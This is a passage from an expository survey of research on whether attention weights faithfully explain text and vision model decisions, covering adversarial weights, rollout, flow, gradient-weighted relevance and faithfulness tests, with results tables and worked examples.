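The milder adversaries were about as accurate as the original networks, so training can produce a network that makes similar decisions with clearly different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that most of their results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate. But they called the effect in Jain and Wallace's separate searches "a considerable exaggeration", because a trained adversary had to change its outputs more to reach the same divergence. For a review that began "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained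 adversary gave more than 0.1 to each of several words.

The IMDB film review results support Jain and Wallace more than this conclusion suggests. The most divergent adversary's attention weights barely overlapped with the original network's, but it still did slightly better than the network with equal weights. On the diabetes notes, the same degree of divergence lowered F1 by about 0.13 and left the adversary well below the network with equal weights. The weights are therefore much harder to replace on the diabetes notes than on film reviews, as expected when a few words are decisive.

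Other researchers have even trained models whose weights hide an input that the models use.

### Using the weights to guide a simpler network

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They built a simpler network that processes each word separately. They gave it a fixed set of weights for each text, in both training and testing, and let it learn everything else. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The table gives the network's F1 with different weights.

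| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than those the simpler network learned, and on IMDB they made it as accurate as the full recurrent network. Adversarial weights were much worse on all four tasks except anemia, where the adversary's weights were closer to the original ones than in the other tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that learned weights contain information about which words matter and that adversarial weights are not equally good alternatives.

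The results are evidence against learned weights being arbitrary. But weights can help one network classify text without explaining another network's decisions. Suppose a network always put its weight on a full stop in positive reviews and on a comma in negative ones. A simpler network could then classify every review correctly from the punctuation mark that received the weight, even if the original network's decisions depended on other words. The weights can carry information about those words because the original network reads the whole text before computing them.

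The poor results of the adversarial weights have a similar limitation. The adversary that supplied the IMDB weights scored 0.905, with an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights. It was therefore just as good at the task, but its weights worked poorly in a network that encodes words separately, probably because the adversary's encoder had learned to move the evidence to the positions that received the weight. Its weights would then accurately show which vectors it used but be a poor guide to the words at those positions.

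### What both sides accept

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that very different weights can give nearly the same output in recurrent classifiers, at least on some tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". They also agreed that if one model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, its weights do not show how the inputs lead to the output. Jain and Wallace agreed that a decision can have more than one plausible explanation and that other kinds of attention might behave differently.

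Jain and Wallace concluded from this that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations and that people should not treat it as if it did. Wiegreffe and Pinter think that whether attention explains a decision depends on the task and on the kind of explanation someone wants. In their view, a plausible explanation does not have to be the only one. They take the demand for uniqueness seriously when an explanation is meant to be faithful, but they want the competing weights to come from a trained network. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a later article for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) wrote that alternative weights exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and they advised researchers to test each model and data set separately.

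That advice seems sound given how differently the diabetes notes and the film reviews behaved. It also means that neither title is a safe general statement about attention. The four researchers later wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) together. The wider argument continued, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) introduced newcomers to it.

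### Tasks with a second text

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only classifiers that read one text. Vashishth and colleagues also altered the attention weights in tasks where the query comes from a second text or from the state of a translation decoder. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the translation task (Multi30k, English and German), where it gives a BLEU score. The middle column is for networks trained with equal weights from the start. The last column is for networks whose weights the researchers shuffled after normal training.

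| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 66.7 | 66.2 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 8.6 |
| bAbI, easiest task (questions about stories) | 96.1 | 51.7 | 28.3 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

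The classifiers lost so much less partly because the words in a review mostly support the same verdict. A story about several people, by contrast, contains the answers to several questions, and the network has to select the right one.

The design of the networks probably explains much of the rest. The SNLI network has to decide whether a claim, the second sentence, follows from the first sentence. Its final layer receives only a weighted sum of vectors from the first sentence, so the claim can influence the output only by changing the weights. With equal weights, the network has no information about the claim. It then scored 33.9%, almost exactly what guessing among three answers would give. The CNN and bAbI networks have the same design, with a question in place of the claim.

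These weights are indispensable, and Jain and Wallace's conclusion does not carry over to such tasks without further evidence. But the large drops show mainly that the weights carry the information from the second text, not that a word with twice the weight of another is more important. Shuffling the weights might reduce performance much less in a network that also passed the question directly to its final layer, even if its attention maps looked the same.

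Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling attention weights did substantial damage in transformers too, even when the input was a single text. However, they shuffled the weights in more and more layers, and each shuffle also disturbs the vectors passed to later layers. The result is good evidence that transformers need their attention weights, but it reveals little about whether the weights in one layer explain a decision.

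### People's ratings of attention maps

If several sets of weights can lead to the same decision, one might prefer the set that makes sense to people. Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to a prediction. For each of two tasks, they saw a mix of 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights.

On IMDB, annotators found the original weights meaningful in 84% of cases and the shuffled weights in only 12%, yet shuffling reduced the network's accuracy only from 91% to 84%. On bAbI, annotators again preferred the original weights, by 98.5% to 22%, but shuffling reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%. Because annotators approved of the original weights in both tasks, their approval did not indicate that the decisions depended heavily on the weights in bAbI and only slightly in IMDB.

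An earlier study, *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), used a physician's judgement as evidence that attention can explain decisions. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a network to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to summaries of hospital stays. The network has a separate set of attention weights for each of almost 9,000 codes, so a phrase can have a large weight for one diagnosis and a small weight for another. For 100 predicted codes, they showed the physician the four-word phrase with the largest weight, with a few words of context on either side. They also showed him phrases from three other methods, without naming the methods, and asked him to select every phrase that adequately explained the code.

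| Source of the phrase | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression on single words | 41 | 18 |
| Similar network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Attention did well in this comparison, but the comparison relies on one physician's opinions, and the top two methods differ by only two phrases in each column. Mullenbach and colleagues also left out cases where the similarity method found no matching phrase, which gave that method an advantage.

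The similarity method compares the words of the summary with the official description of the code and uses nothing from inside the network. The phrases it selects can therefore match the network's reasons for choosing the code only by coincidence. The physician found them about as informative as the phrases selected by attention, so his ratings are evidence only that the attention maps are plausible.

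A faithful map could also get a bad rating. Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a system that predicts rain because it has learned that the god of thunder is angry. People would reject that explanation as absurd, but if the system works that way, its designers need to know in order to correct it. Similarly, a physician might mark a phrase about hospital paperwork as uninformative even though the network had used it to assign the code.

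## Tracing attended positions back to the original input

The encoder mixes information from other words into the vector at each position before attention weights those vectors. A physician who sees a highlighted phrase in a hospital note will still assume the weight belongs to those words alone. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups changed the encoder to mix less or tried to trace the weights back through the mixing to the original words.

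### A sentence that turns on "not"

In an invented example, an encoder reads "it was not good" from left to right and stores two numbers for each word. The first is the word's sentiment, which is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for a neutral word. The second is a switch that changes from 0 to 1 at "not" and stays there. While the switch is at 1, the encoder reverses the sign of the sentiment. The output layer uses only the first number, and a negative total means a negative review.

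| Word | Encoded input | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| it | (0, 0) | 0.02 | 0 |
| was | (0, 0) | 0.02 | 0 |
| not | (0, 1) | 0.06 | 0 |
| good | (−1, 1) | 0.90 | −0.90 |

The output is −0.90, and all of it comes from the position of "good". Deleting "not" changes the vector at "good" to (+1, 0), which makes the output positive whatever weights the network then computes. The word "not" therefore determines the decision, even though its position has a weight of 0.06 and contributes nothing to the output.

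An erasure test inside the attention layer, like Serrano and Smith's, would miss the effect of "not". Setting the weight of "not" to zero and rescaling the others gives −0.96, because the vector at "good" still contains the reversal. A reader who takes the highlight there to mean only the word "good" would take the sentence to mean the opposite of what it says.

Real recurrent encoders have no such switch, but they can learn similar behaviour, and those that read in both directions also mix in later words. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, call this "lateral information leakage" and point out that a weight belongs to a word in its context rather than to the word alone. To show the effect, they passed each encoded input by itself through the output layer, as if it had all the weight. The resulting probability shows how that position pushes the prediction.

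In an ordinary network, most words of an example sentence gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Over the AG News test set, positions gave an average probability of 0.887, where 0.5 would be neutral, even though most words in a news article are little help in telling whether it is world or business news. Shuffling the attention weights in such a network changes little because most positions favor the same class. The averages were closer to neutral on IMDB (0.625) and the anemia notes (0.568), where shuffling also had a larger effect.

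### How alike the encoded inputs are

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the encoded inputs in a text are to one another. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between each encoded input and the mean of all those inputs. Its maximum is 1.

Unrelated vectors have a conicity above zero because each is compared with a mean that includes it. For m perpendicular vectors of equal length, the conicity is 1/√m, or 0.25 for a text of 16 words and 0.07 for one of 200. Mohankumar and colleagues found values of 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions, depending on the data set, and 0.43 to 0.77 for recurrent encoders. On IMDB, the values were 0.08 for random directions and 0.69 for the encoder.

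If all the vectors lie in a narrow cone, every weighted sum of them lies in the same cone, so very different weights can produce similar sums. This is a good but not conclusive reason to expect interchangeable weights. The three encoded inputs in the earlier worked example, (2,0), (0,2) and (1,1), have a conicity of 0.80, yet swapping two weights reversed the decision because the output layer depended only on the difference between the two components, which conicity largely doesn't measure.

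Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making the vectors point in more varied directions. Their orthogonal encoder removes from each new state the part that points along the sum of all earlier states. If the earlier states sum to (4,0) and the new state would otherwise be (3,2), the encoder stores (0,2). Their diversity training keeps the encoder's design and adds a constant multiple of the conicity to the error that training minimises. The table gives accuracy in percent.

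| Task | Ordinary encoder | Diversity training | Orthogonal encoder | Words encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Diabetes notes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| SNLI | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| bAbI, second task | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| CNN | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

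Diversity training lowered performance by less than two percentage points on most of these tasks and by about five on CNN. On the two sets of film reviews, however, this drop erased most or all of the ordinary encoder's small advantage over one that doesn't mix words at all. Someone who wants readable weights for film reviews could encode the words separately instead. Diversity training is more useful on Amazon reviews and CNN, where context matters and the network kept most of its benefit.

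The weights passed the 2019 tests much more easily after this training. On several data sets, Mohankumar and colleagues had to remove far fewer encoded inputs, starting with the most heavily weighted, before the decision changed. Shuffling the weights changed the output much more than before. Pearson's r between the weights and the gradients for the input words rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDB, from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon and from 0.16 to 0.70 on the second bAbI task, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

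Diversity training also made the attention maps look better. Punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens in the Yelp reviews, but it received 28.6% of the attention weight in the ordinary network and only 3.1% after diversity training. Annotators compared the two networks' maps on 200 examples from each of four data sets. They preferred the new maps in 62.2% (SNLI) to 99.0% (the easiest bAbI task) of cases, which is evidence only that those maps are more plausible.

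Making the vectors different doesn't guarantee that each one represents its own word. An encoder that stored every word's information one position to the right could have low conicity, and every attention weight would still fall on the wrong word. The weights' agreement with gradients is better evidence, because these gradients measure the effect of the input words and not only of the encoded inputs.

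### Tying each vector to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder used training methods to strengthen the link between each word and its encoded vector. A network first looks up a vector for each word, called its embedding, and the encoder turns the embeddings into encoded inputs. One method, tying, penalises the average squared distance between each encoded input and the embedding of the word at the same position. Another hides a random 15% of the words and trains the encoder both to predict them and to classify the text. Earlier work on transformers had found that this prediction task makes a network retain more information about its input.

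The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for networks with additive attention, along with the points lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights after training.

| Texts | Ordinary | Loss | Tying | Loss | Hidden words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
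| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
| Anemia notes | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and made the decisions depend much more on the particular weights. It also made neutral words more neutral. On AG News, the average position's probability fell from 0.887 to 0.615.

A greater loss after shuffling still doesn't show that the words with the largest weights are the ones responsible. Tutek and Šnajder say that their changes are not enough to make attention a reliable explanation. They would like tests on texts in which people have marked the relevant words, but such tests would again measure plausibility.

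They also estimated the mutual information between each encoded input and its word's embedding. For the most frequent words on IMDB, it rose from 2.46 in the ordinary network to 5.19 with tying. It rose almost as much, to 5.00, when they merely added the embedding to the encoded input, as the residual connections in transformers do, but the average position in that network was still almost as one-sided as before (0.609, compared with 0.625). Adding the embedding puts the word's own information into the vector without removing information from other words. A vector can therefore identify its word very well even when most of what it contributes to the decision comes from other words.

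No training method can remove the mixing completely without losing information about word order. If a classifier with a fixed query encodes every word separately, it gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same output, because both contain the same vectors and a weighted sum doesn't depend on their order. A network needs some mixing to tell them apart. The tying penalty is a compromise that discourages mixing where the task doesn't require it.

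Mixing also seems to increase with depth. In preliminary experiments, Tutek and Šnajder stacked recurrent layers in the ordinary network. On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered the score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. They advise caution about these results because they didn't adjust the settings for the deeper networks.

### How much of a token survives in a transformer

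Transformers have many more layers, and each one mixes tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They gave the 12-layer version 408 sentence pairs, averaging 58 tokens per pair.

For each vector inside the network, they computed how strongly it responds to a slight change in each input token. A token's share is the response to that token divided by the sum of the responses to all tokens. The median share of the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, a position's own token always had the largest share. Another token had a larger share in 18% of cases by the sixth layer and in 30% of cases in the last two layers.

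A share of 10.7% is small, but about six times what each token would have if all 58 counted equally. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear formula to convert a vector from the last layer back into an input embedding, then looked for the closest match in the same text. This method identified the right token 93% of the time. The two results are compatible because picking one token out of 58 requires only a recognisable trace of it. As with the recurrent networks, being able to tell which word a vector started from doesn't mean that the vector mainly holds information about that word.

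Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, found less mixing in each individual step. They split the result of an attention step into a part from the position's own vector and a part from all the other positions, and compared the lengths of the two parts. Based on the attention weights alone, 97.1% of the result in BERT would come from other positions. When they included the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it, the figure fell to 18.8% on average, and it was 16.2% in RoBERTa, a similar model. The figure fell because the residual connection carries much larger vectors than the attention heads produce.

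The two groups calculated contributions differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 30.6% that Brunner and colleagues found after one layer. Brunner and colleagues summed the sizes of many separate responses. Kobayashi and colleagues first added the vectors from the other positions, so that opposite contributions cancelled, and then measured the length of the sum. They also examined only the attention step, whereas the gradients of Brunner and colleagues cover the whole layer.

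### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed to correct for mixing by combining the attention weights of all layers. Their simpler method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It then adds up all the routes from an input token to a position in the last layer:

1. Average the weights of all the heads in a layer.
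2. Add the identity matrix, which gives each position a weight of 1 on itself, to represent the residual connection.
3. Divide by two so that the weights at each position sum to one again.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices of all the layers together.

For example, suppose a transformer with two layers and two heads reads only "not good". Each cell in the table gives the share of "not", then the share of "good".

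| Step | Position of "not" | Position of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first head | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Layer 1, second head | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, average | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Layer 1 with the residual connection | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Layer 2, average | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Layer 2 with the residual connection | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Rollout over both layers | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.55 |

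The last row comes from the matrix product. At the position of "good", the second layer takes 0.1 from the vector at "not", which is 0.9 "not", and 0.9 from the vector at "good", which is 0.4 "not". The total share of "not" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. A map of the second layer alone would show a weight of only 0.2 on "not", because it leaves out what the first layer moved into the vector at "good".

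The result depends heavily on the equal split between attention and the residual connection. If the residual connection instead supplied 80% of each new vector, the share of "not" would fall from 0.45 to 0.19. Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a similar split is closer to the truth in BERT. They found that 18.8% of each result comes from other positions, while rollout's assumption implies 48.6%. The error grows with depth. Over 12 layers, keeping half of a vector at each layer leaves about 0.02% of the original by the direct route, while keeping 81% leaves about 8%.

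### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, it computes the largest amount that could flow between that token and a chosen position in the last layer without exceeding any capacity. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow takes the minimum of the weights along a route, while rollout multiplies them.

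In the example, the route from the final position of "good" to the input "not" through the vector at "not" has capacities of 0.1 and 0.9, so it carries 0.1. The route through the vector at "good" has capacities of 0.9 and 0.4, so it carries 0.4. The total is 0.5. The same calculation for the input "good" gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The totals for the two inputs add up to more than one because the program computes each maximum separately, so they are not shares of a whole.

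Flow is also much slower. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimate, doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

To test both methods, they trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because its subject is "key". They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They also computed gradients for the input tokens. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method and these two measures over 2,000 sentences, where 1 means identical rankings.

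| Method | Replacing tokens | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout to the last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow to the last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow are clearly better guides to the input than the last layer's weights. But the first layer's unprocessed weights did about as well as rollout. This supports the idea that mixing is the problem, since the vectors entering the first layer have not yet mixed. It also weakens the case for the more elaborate methods, at least in this small network.

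The advantage almost disappeared in a larger model, DistilBERT, which is itself a smaller version of BERT. On 100 film-review sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout and flow may work well on the verb task mainly because one or two words decide the answer. Abnar and Zuidema warned that they were making many simplifying assumptions. They also warned that both methods would favour early tokens in models whose tokens can draw only on earlier ones, which include most text-generating models.

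### The missing feed-forward layers

The biggest omission in rollout and flow is the feed-forward network that follows the attention step in every transformer layer. It processes each position separately, so the routes between positions in Abnar and Zuidema's calculation are still correct. But it transforms the mixed vector non-linearly and can amplify what came from one token while suppressing what came from another.

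Suppose a vector contains the numbers a = 1 because of "not" and b = 1 because of "good", and the feed-forward network computes a + b − 1, replacing negative results with zero. The result is 1 with both words and 0 if either is missing. Rollout would still assign 45% of the credit to "not" and 55% to "good", but no such division describes a result that depends on having both words. Kobayashi and colleagues also left out feed-forward networks and named them as future work.

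Rollout and flow also leave out the vectors that the weights multiply, so a token can receive a large share even if its vector has almost no effect. They use nothing from the output layer either, so they produce the same map for every decision. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map explaining the label "dog" is identical to the one explaining "cat".

### Weighting by gradients and relevance

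Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, present a method that works backwards from the decision. For a chosen class, such as "dog", it computes two numbers for every attention weight in every layer. The first is the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to that weight, similar to the gradient Serrano and Smith used in their rankings. The second is a relevance value from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides the final score among the numbers that produced it, then repeats this for each share, layer by layer, back through the network.

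The method multiplies the two numbers and sets negative products to zero, so a head that works against the chosen class no longer adds to the map. It then averages over the heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies across layers, much as rollout does.

Residual connections make the relevance values unstable. If a layer adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion to these inputs assigns them 1,000 and −999. The total is still correct, but the parts are far too large. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance at each such addition so that neither side can receive more than the total.

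They tested the method on a vision transformer, which cuts a photograph into patches and treats them as tokens. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in each of 50,000 photographs, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the network's accuracy as they did so. They also compared the maps with outlines that people had drawn around the objects in 4,276 images. All figures in the table are percentages.

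| Test | Attention weights, last layer | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | 23.99 | 20.05 | 17.03 |
| Accuracy, least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) | 45.55 | 53.10 | 54.16 |
| Pixels assigned correctly to object or background | 67.84 | 73.54 | 79.70 |

Chefer and colleagues describe their method's lead in the removal tests as large. It is large compared with the last layer's weights, but rollout was only one to three points behind. The lead is greater when the maps are compared with outlines of objects, but that comparison is weaker evidence of faithfulness. A network might recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and a faithful map would then include the water and score lower. The same caution applies to their film-review test, where the method matched the passages that people had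 marked as reasons better than the alternatives did.

A version that uses only the last layer, without multiplying across layers, scored 18.01, 52.43 and 78.32 on the three tests, close to the full method. Most of the improvement over the plain weights therefore came from the gradients and relevance values, and tracing the result back through the layers added relatively little.

Unlike rollout, this method accounts for the feed-forward networks, because both the gradients and the relevance values pass through them. But it still reduces each attention layer to one number per pair of positions before multiplying the layers together, so it can't represent a result that depends on two tokens in combination.

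Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then simplified the method by dropping the relevance values and multiplying each gradient by the attention weight. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −1 counts as zero, because negative products are set to zero, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 3 counts as 0.3. The simpler version also works for models that combine images with text and models with a separate encoder and decoder, where the original method had no rule for attention between two sets of tokens.

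### What later comparisons found

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods, including rollout and both versions by Chefer and colleagues. For each example, they removed the input with the largest score and checked whether the network's confidence changed in the direction the score implied. If a method marks a word as the main support for a decision, removing that word should make the network less confident.

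Every method failed this test some of the time. On a set of questions about images, the input with the largest attention weight counted against the decision in 40% of cases. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced this to 6%, and on Yelp reviews it reduced the rate from 31% to 2%. Among the methods for transformers, the simplified version by Chefer and colleagues did best overall, though Liu and colleagues tested only two transformers, both on questions about images. Almost all the methods failed more often as the researchers added layers to a network.

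The test checks only the sign of one input's effect per example, so a method could pass it and still rank the other inputs badly. But it did reveal that in some models, the input with the highest plain attention weight often had an effect of the wrong sign. The usual removal tests had missed this problem, scoring plain attention weights about as well as gradient-weighted ones.

Rollout did poorly when other researchers applied it to models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023) introduced a method that alters the attention to individual tokens and records the effect on the output. On a set of questions about short passages, this method's precision in finding the relevant words was 73.7 out of 100, compared with 23.1 for rollout. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for a different kind of transformer, so it had to be adapted. Attention flow was too slow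 to include in the comparison.

Researchers still use rollout for transformers that classify images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it because it stays close to the routes that information takes through the network, but notes that it doesn't distinguish between classes. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the objection that rollout ignores non-linear transformations. It also says rollout omits residual connections, though rollout does include them and gives them a fixed share. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) avoids most of these objections by using rollout only to describe how attention connects the inputs across layers, not as an exact account of how the vectors change.

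## Why a large weight can have a small effect

An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors they multiply, so a large weight can add little to the sum. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, nearly seven times as long, although the map shows that position a third as brightly. Mixing also makes it hard to say which word a weight belongs to, but the problem of hidden value vectors would remain even if every vector in a transformer represented only its own word.

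### The length of the weighted vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed scoring each position by the length of its weighted vector. They include the head's part of the output matrix because, like the value matrix, it can stretch or shrink a vector. If f(x) is a token's vector after both matrices, its score is the weight α times the length of f(x).

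They applied this to the 144 heads of BERT, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Each extract contained two paragraphs, with a start token at the beginning and a separator token after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that separators receive very large weights, although changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words. They suspected that a head puts its weight on a separator when the text does not contain the information the head uses.

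The vector lengths support this suspicion. The start token, separators, commas and full stops had large weights but generally contributed little to the heads' outputs because their vectors were short. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

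For ordinary words, then, the vectors' lengths don't systematically cancel the weights. The lengths still vary, typically by about 22% either side of a head's average. This can change which of two words contributes more when their weights are similar, but rarely when one weight is three times the other. Some heads vary far more, and in the most extreme one the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

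Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 between its rarity and its weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the influence of words such as "the" mostly by shortening their vectors, and a map of the weights alone makes these words look more important than they are.

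Kobayashi and colleagues also trained transformers to translate from German to English and compared their attention with word alignments made by people. When they linked each English word to the German word with the largest weight, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8%. Linking it to the word with the longest weighted vector instead reduced the error rate to 25.0%, between those of two standard alignment programs (28.4% and 21.0%). They attribute the improvement mainly to tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which had large weights but short vectors.

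These error rates are for the English word the decoder had just received. For the word it was about to produce, the best layer's error was much higher, at 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with vector lengths. Koehn and Knowles had found German-to-English weights that seemed to be off by one position. This may be a related effect, although their network was recurrent.

### Inputs that count against the decision

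A vector's length doesn't show its direction. If the rest of the network uses only the first component of a head's output, the vector (0, 3) has no effect despite its length, and (−1, 0) counts against whatever (1, 0) supports. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can also cancel completely, though both would look important if judged by length. The weights αₜ in the one-layer classifier had the same problem, because they were never negative even when the contributions αₜ(θ·hₜ) were.

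Liu and colleagues measured how often this matters with their faithfulness violation test. The test removes the input with the largest score and checks whether the model's confidence changes in the direction the score implies. Attention weights are always positive, so they fail the test whenever removing the most heavily weighted input makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero, and replacing them with a blank token) and averaged the results.

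The table gives the percentage of examples on which each method failed. The first column of figures covers recurrent and convolutional networks with attention, and the second covers two transformers that answer questions about images. The integrated gradients method adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Scores | Other attention networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
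| Random | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weight | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Weight × vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Relevance values of the last layer's heads | – | 46.1 |
| Rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues, with relevance values | – | 26.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues, simplified | – | 21.2 |

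In the transformers, the attention weights did barely better than random scores. These weights came from the last layer, where information from different tokens is most mixed, so the result may not apply to other layers. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector helped only a little, as expected, since the resulting score can never be negative.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a method needs to be able to give negative scores, but their follow-up test suggests that the size of the gradient matters as well as its sign. On Yelp reviews, multiplying the attention weights by only the gradient's sign gave a failure rate of 16%, and multiplying them by only its size gave 15%, compared with 2% for the whole gradient. On AG News, the whole gradient gave 3%, the size alone 7% and the sign alone 18%. The size alone probably did much better than the sign there because inputs with strong effects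 usually support the model's answer, since the model would otherwise have chosen a different one.

The failures are evidence against treating the words with large weights as reasons for the answer, but not against treating the weights as a record of which words the head read from.

### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues found that when a text is long enough, a head's output does not determine its weights, even if every value vector is known exactly.

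Suppose a head gives n tokens the weights a₁ to aₙ, and each value vector has m components. If the weights change by the amounts d₁ to dₙ, the output stays the same as long as

d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + … + dₙvₙ = 0

A change to the n weights leaves the weighted sum of the value vectors the same if it satisfies one equation for each of the vectors' m components. When n is larger than m, at least n − m independent changes satisfy all the equations. With 512 tokens and value vectors of 64 components, that makes at least 448. The weights must still sum to one, so the changes to the individual weights must add up to zero. This extra equation leaves at least 447 independent changes.

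The alternative weights in the recurrent classifiers gave nearly the same final decision. Here the head's whole output is identical, so the difference in weights cannot affect any later layer.

The weights must also stay positive, which limits how far they can move. Suppose three tokens have value vectors of a single component, 1, 2 and 4, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The output is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9. The changes 2, −3 and 1 add up to zero and leave the output alone, because 2 × 1 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 0. Any multiple of them does the same:

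| Multiple added | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 1.9 |
| −0.2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 1.9 |

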